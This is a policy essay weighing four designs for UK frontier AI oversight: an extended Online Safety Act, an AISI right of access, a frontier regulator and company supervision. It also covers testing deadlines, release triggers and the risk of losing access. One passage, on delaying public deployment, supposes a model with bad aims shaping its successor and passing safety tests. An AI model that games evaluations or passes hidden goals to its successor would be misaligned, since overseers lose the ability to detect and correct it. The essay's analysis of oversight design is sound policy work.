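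Two parliamentary committees reopened the question that autumn. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill, a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI and a new regulator. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, describes a single independent body that could set codes of practice, require transparency and impose sanctions. People would also take concerns about an organisation's use of AI to this body. The committee's examples of harm include sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline. A regulator with such a wide remit might have little time for one company's unreleased model. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments.

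The second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concentrated on frontier models. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes the first hearing, on 13 October, where former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee reported five weeks later and identified ten gaps. Besides access, internal deployment and the power to halt a model, these include the lack of agreed limits on acceptable risk, safety evidence before release, compulsory incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

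The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also suggested a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Before it can block a launch, the European Commission has to show a breach, which is difficult. The duty could spare a British regulator this difficulty, because releasing a model with a known danger and inadequate safeguards could itself be a breach.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Burnham, seemed to move towards the committee's position. He told MPs that developers should report incidents rapidly and that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should check how they manage risk, according to Byrne's transcript. On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, called for developers to give independent researchers access before release, and compared this to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. But the next day the business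 secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests. He argued that such a law would do little to restrain frontier development, because most of it happens in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

Reynolds's position is hard to reconcile with the government's own October clause, which would let ministers inspect AI companies and test their platforms, unless ministers want the option of testing a model without obliging every developer to submit one. Business Quarter says the government's immediate aim is an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, although Burnham has kept open the possibility of acting sooner.

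### Four possible designs

Parliament could extend the Online Safety Act, give AISI a legal right to test models, create a frontier regulator, or require continuous supervision of the companies. The table sets out what the law for each option would need to include.

| Clause | Extended Online Safety Act | AISI right of access | Frontier regulator | Company supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Developers that ministers name | Frontier developers with customers or staff in the UK | The same developers | The whole company, including its research teams |
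| Trigger | The naming of the developer | First internal use, and each major new version | A training threshold, then internal use and release | The company's size or spending on AI |
| Purpose | A new Ofcom function covering hacking, weapons and loss of control | Measuring severe risks and advising ministers | Enforcing safety duties | Judging whether the company controls its risks |
| Testing right | New tests and live viewing, even if no service uses the model | Hands-on testing, including without safeguards | AISI tests and the regulator can order more | Standing access to models, records and staff |
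| Confidentiality | Ofcom's existing limits, with extra protection for model secrets | Limits on sharing with regulators and other governments | Rules on what AISI passes to the regulator | Supervisors can read everything but publish little |
| Power to stop | A new power to delay a release | None; ministers would need their own | Yes | Yes, including over internal use |

### Extending the Online Safety Act

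Ofcom can already send an information notice to a developer with no public product, but it can't make the developer allow live viewing, and ignoring the notice is not a crime. Parliament could fix both problems by adding named frontier developers to the list in section 100(5) and extending the offences to them. It would also have to extend live viewing from systems "used by a service" to models that no service uses yet.

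Changing the purpose of the powers would be a much bigger step. Parliament would have to give Ofcom a new function covering dangers such as hacking and loss of control. Ministers could not do this through the regulations they already plan for chatbots. Ofcom would also need safety duties to enforce, or it could do little with the answers it received. If Parliament added those duties and a power to delay a release, it would be putting most of a frontier AI law into the Online Safety Act.

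Suppose Parliament had made these changes and ministers had already named Company B, which has no public service. In the earlier example, Ofcom needs five weeks to get from a draft notice to an answer, so to have test results when staff start using the model in week 1, it would have to send the draft five weeks earlier. It could then require weekly updates, and in week 3 an official could watch by video as Company B repeated a hacking test. If the results in week 6 were alarming, Ofcom could use its new power to delay the launch. The Act's existing blocking orders would not help, because they cut a service off from its users and this model has no public users.

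Supporters of this approach can argue that Ofcom already has lawyers, investigators and experience of questioning American companies. Using it would save time, though perhaps less than it seems. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but the duty to assess the risk of illegal content took effect more than 16 months later. Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law who helped devise the Act's approach, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 3 November 2026 that enforcement was only just beginning.

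Witnesses at the same hearing also doubted that Ofcom was using the powers it had. Sir Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, said the Act allowed Ofcom to do more than it was prepared to do. Woods noted that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions. If Ofcom treated its new function in the same way, a general instruction to look into severe AI risks might produce very little. Parliament would have to name the dangers and the evidence it wanted.

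Ofcom also already has a lot to do. It recently reported no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them took effect. Ministers and parents will keep pressing it on child safety, while the public may not press it about an unreleased model until something goes wrong. Regulators told MPs in February that new powers would not be enough without more money, according to Computer Weekly. A separate team within Ofcom, with its own budget, would reduce the risk that frontier work always came second to Ofcom's existing duties.

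Letting a content regulator hold back a model also raises a free speech objection. Part of Ofcom's job is to tell companies how to deal with illegal and harmful speech. If it delayed a model for security reasons it couldn't publish, some people would suspect that the real reason was what the model said about politics. That worry is reasonable, because officials in China use their approval system to control political speech.

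Parliament could limit the power to named dangers and forbid Ofcom from considering a model's lawful opinions. A developer could then challenge a political decision in court. Some cases would still be difficult, because instructions for making a virus more dangerous are also speech, and a model that teaches virology well may help both students and attackers. A separate regulator would face the same cases, but it would not also be negotiating with the same companies about what their users could post.

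### A right of access for AISI

AISI already has the testers, so a legal right of access could produce results sooner than the other designs. The law would need to give AISI access to versions without safeguards and records of the model's reasoning, and require developers to give enough help to make the tests work. Developers would also need to give notice of important new versions, since a test of an early snapshot can soon be out of date. Because AISI is part of government, Parliament could give the power to a minister and let AISI's staff use it. The October clause seems closest to this design.

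In the eight-week example, AISI would receive the model in week 1 and could finish a set of runs like the Zero Energy test by the end of week 2. The developer would then have several weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and AISI could test the final version in week 7. This would be a large improvement on a system where the developer can decline.

The company could still disagree with AISI's findings and launch on time. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. A right of access alone wouldn't guarantee it either. Westminster Brief reports that the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. AISI could not have ordered xAI or X to act even if it had predicted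 those images.

Deadlines create another difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an American proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, the US government's testing body, before a model's release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release one if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. The same would be true in Britain. If five models arrived at once, each took one team three weeks to test and the deadline was four weeks, AISI would need five teams, because no team could finish two models in time. With three teams, AISI would miss the deadline for two models, and the companies could legally release them untested.

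Some campaigners, including ControlAI, would go further and turn AISI into the regulator. This would put the people who find a danger in charge of dealing with it. Companies might then tell AISI less, for fear that it would use what it learned against them.

That fear might arise even with a separate regulator, if AISI advised it. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie calls this a serious concern and proposes strict limits on what the two bodies can share. He notes that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to Ofcom or the competition regulator. He also thinks voluntary cooperation may weaken anyway, because a company that AISI tells about a danger could face a negligence claim if it does nothing.

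Ritchie's answer works for routine information, but the limits can't be absolute. If AISI discovered in week 3 that a model could break into well-defended networks, and AISI was not allowed to tell the regulator, the regulator could not act before week 8. The law would need an exception for severe dangers, defined clearly enough that companies knew in advance what AISI would pass on.

Testing access also brings a security risk. A government office that held copies of several companies' best models would be an obvious target for spies, and a list of ways round the models' safeguards might be nearly as valuable to them. Testers can reduce the risk by working on the developer's servers without copying the weights. They would then have to rely on the developer not to watch the tests, which is why the EU lets the Commission have certain logs switched off. The American government might also object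 to British officials having the weights of a model it considered important to national security. A right to use a model without its safeguards would raise fewer objections than a right to copy its weights.

### A separate regulator advised by AISI

The dedicated regulator that the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed could work in this way. AISI would test the models, and the regulator would decide what action to take. Ritchie prefers a single regulator for the models themselves partly because it can impose a requirement on the one company able to meet it. If a model's safeguards are too easy to bypass with prompts, the developer can fix them once for the thousands of businesses that use the model, which can't fix them themselves.

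Lord Harper, a minister in the last Conservative government, opposes a single AI regulator. He told the Lords in June that existing regulators should adopt common principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). This approach is sensible for AI used in hospitals or banks, where existing regulators know the setting, but no existing regulator has the job of deciding whether a model is safe to use inside the company that made it.

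The clause that lets the regulator stop a model is the hardest to write. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic itself supported letting officials halt or discourage the release of a model that could well cause a catastrophe, but it warned against overly broad powers.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Washington in October sets a very high bar for blocking a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge could prohibit a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

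Suppose AISI found in week 6 that a model without its safeguards could break into a well-defended company network every time. Under a rule like Anthropic's, the government would have to show that an attack causing $1 billion of damage was imminent. It would probably lose, because nobody outside the company had the model and customers would receive a version with safeguards.

An approval system would reverse the burden of proof. The company would have to show that its safeguards worked, and it could not release the model until the evidence was complete. This would stop more of the dangerous models from being released, but it would also delay more of the harmless ones.

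A temporary hold is a possible compromise. The regulator could delay a model for 30 days on reasonable suspicion, and then need a court's approval to continue. If it acted at the start of week 6, the hold would end early in week 10, about two weeks after the planned launch. That would give AISI time to test the safeguards, and would limit the company's delay to about a fortnight if the regulator was mistaken. The hold would also have to cover internal use, or the company could keep using the model for whatever had worried the regulator.

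A new body would take time to set up and would probably recruit from AISI, which could leave both short of testers. Metreweli put AISI's funding at £80 million a year and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion. But a frontier regulator would not need to be as large as Ofcom. The Institute for Security and Technology counted about five frontier companies and thought that, with so few, the government might carry out assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

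### Release as the trigger

A law could tie its main duties to a model's release, as many existing rules do. Companies already test their models and publish system cards at that point, so officials can add a requirement without inventing a new process. A release is also much easier to define than "extensive" internal use.

One objection to requiring a safety report before release is that the report comes due when the company is under pressure to launch. By week 7, engineers and customers are waiting and a competitor may be about to launch. Staff will file the report because they can't release the model without it, but they may rush it and put off more useful safety work. A company that reports every three months, or within a month of a launch, has less reason to rush. It also can't avoid the report by keeping its model private.

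Regular reports also have a weakness, because a dangerous model may appear the day after one is due. Officials then have to judge the new model by evidence about the last one until the next report. That is reasonable if each model is only slightly better than the last and the company's safeguards have some margin. It becomes less reasonable as AI speeds up the company's research, so the reports would have to become more frequent.

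Delaying a release can also widen the gap between the models that companies use internally and those the public can see. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, warns against such delays unless companies also slow development and internal use. Its main concern is that a model that has bad aims, or serves only a few people, could help build its successor and pass those aims on before the public had seen either model. Checking the successor just before release might then be too late, particularly if it was clever enough to pass the tests.

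According to the essay, delay has other drawbacks. The public and policymakers learn less about what AI can do, outside researchers get fewer chances to study it or use it to make AI safer, and the company keeps an advantage over everyone else. The essay gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had been using for four months without a general release, and argues that the company should probably have released it soon after training.

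The main reply is that delaying release helps prevent misuse. A delay gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before criminals can use the model, and it may be the only effective protection against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces this risk in the short term, but is less sure about the effect over several years. It also accepts that the biggest disadvantage of release is plausibly that competitors can use the model to speed up their own research. The case for checking before release is even stronger for open-weight models.

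These arguments support keeping a check before release, but not making it the only one. In the eight-week example, if a regulator had delayed the launch from week 8 to week 12 while staff kept using the model for research, it would have protected the public from misuse of the model. But it would also have given the company four more weeks to build a successor that nobody else could examine. A regulator concerned about how the model behaved, rather than who might misuse it, should have restricted the research first.

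### Supervising the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies instead of individual models. They would apply the rules to a developer based on a feature of its business, such as how much it spends on AI research. Much of the risk depends on the company's behaviour, including how it protects its weights and what it lets its models do internally. A threshold based on training also becomes less useful when developers improve models by other means, such as giving them more computing power for each answer. A spending threshold exempts small companies, and large ones can't avoid it by changing how they train their models.

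Bank supervision shows how this could work. Supervisors meet banks regularly, examine their accounts, ask for data, send in outside experts and can restrict what a bank does, without waiting for it to launch a new product. A supervisor of an AI company could read its incident records, talk to its engineers and order changes long before a launch. METR's team at Anthropic already does some of this work, but it has no power to order anything.

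In the eight-week example, the supervisors would know about the model before training ended, because the company would have discussed its plans with them. In week 1 they could check which staff had access and which safeguards were off. If the company wanted to let the model start training runs in week 3, they could ask for a new assessment and withhold permission until they had read it. They could also have AISI test the model. The supervision would not change if the company decided in week 7 never to release the model, since release plays almost no part in this design, unlike in the other three.

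A spending threshold could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model with an efficient method, so the regulator would need a power to add companies to its list. Supervisors who work with the same people every day may also start to see things as they do. Britain's banks had supervisors before the 2008 financial crisis, and Ritchie uses that period as an example of officials mistaking light regulation for good economic policy. Rotating supervisors between companies and publishing the reasons for major decisions would help.

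Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out a plan in November that combines supervision of developers with limits on their models. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and audits, and give evaluators access much like an employee's. The government could block risky training, though Amodei does not want a general pause. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises this as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people.

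The wait would change the eight-week example more than any test would. If it began when training ended, staff could not use the model for AI research until week 9 at the earliest, or week 13 if the wait lasted 90 days. The public would have had the model since week 8. This largely addresses the worry about a gap between internal and public models, at least for research. *Beware delaying public deployment* expresses a similar preference that companies release models that can automate AI research, or nearly can, before using them for it. The rule would be difficult to enforce without people inside the company, because outsiders could not see an engineer asking the model for help with an experiment. Officials would also have to define "much stronger".

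David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules in its own interest, often to keep competitors out, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic could afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a new company could. It also helped define the good safety practice that the law would then require of everyone.

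The criticism is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. An expensive audit for every developer would favour large companies, but a threshold based on spending or revenue would spare most small ones. The wait would hurt the leading companies most, since they have the models worth waiting for, although it could also hold back a rival that had almost caught up. Anthropic's earlier draft bill gives more cause for suspicion, because the government would rarely meet its test for stopping a model. The best protection is for legislators to treat the plan as evidence from an interested party and set the thresholds themselves.

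### The risk of losing access

Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, so a British regulator would often depend on their wish to do business in Britain. It could refuse to let a company sell a new model in Britain unless the company allowed testing. If the company never meant to sell that model, the regulator would have to threaten to block its existing products instead. Either way, the regulator would enforce the law by threatening the same loss of access that Reynolds fears.

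The regulator could supervise some companies more easily than others. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so supervisors could meet many of the people who build its models. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Britain but do most of their work in America. British supervisors of a foreign bank can rely partly on its home supervisor, but American AI companies have no equivalent because the federal testing framework is voluntary.

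GovAI, a research organisation, provides the best evidence on whether regulation has so far reduced Britain's access to frontier AI. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of them (about 26) in the UK and 11% in the EU. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across both markets mainly to regulation. Reynolds is therefore right that regulation can delay models.

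But the delays rarely affected the best models. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, though developers there could use the model through their own software from the start. Meta had the highest rate of delays, about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. Delays became less common over time, and the study found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

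The study can't show what would happen if Britain required a safety test before release. The EU's AI Act is the nearest comparison. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any model, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until two months after the data ended. Data protection law also differs from a compulsory test because a company can often comply by changing how it handles data, whereas a test can't go ahead until the tester is ready and the developer hands over the model.

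Events since May give Reynolds a better argument than the study does. If British law had required AISI's tests before a UK launch, American companies would have had to choose between defying the White House's September request and not launching in Britain. British customers might then have faced a delay unrelated to safety in Britain, lasting at least the 17 days until reports that the White House had changed its mind.

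The same events also weaken his case for doing without a law, because Britain can lose access whether or not it legislates. American export controls had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. In July, researchers told MPs that the UK could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europe than regulation.

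Ritchie argues that a regulator would strengthen Britain's position, since a government that can refuse a model has something to negotiate with. He accepts that refusing one would not protect Britain from every danger. A virus designed with an American model would still cross the border, and British scientists might want that model to help find a treatment. He thinks this argument for access works best where defence is easier than attack. Vaccines are usually harder to make than the viruses they protect against, so access to the same model might not help enough.

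How much access to AI models Britain would risk losing depends heavily on what happens when a test is late. If every launch required an AISI certificate, a shortage of testers or an instruction from Washington could keep a model out of the country indefinitely. A law could instead allow a launch after a fixed period unless the regulator had found a specific danger, and require the company to allow testing as soon as it legally could. Companies would then have less reason to avoid the British market, but a foreign government could still prevent testing before release. The regulator would have to decide whether the missing test alone justified a delay.
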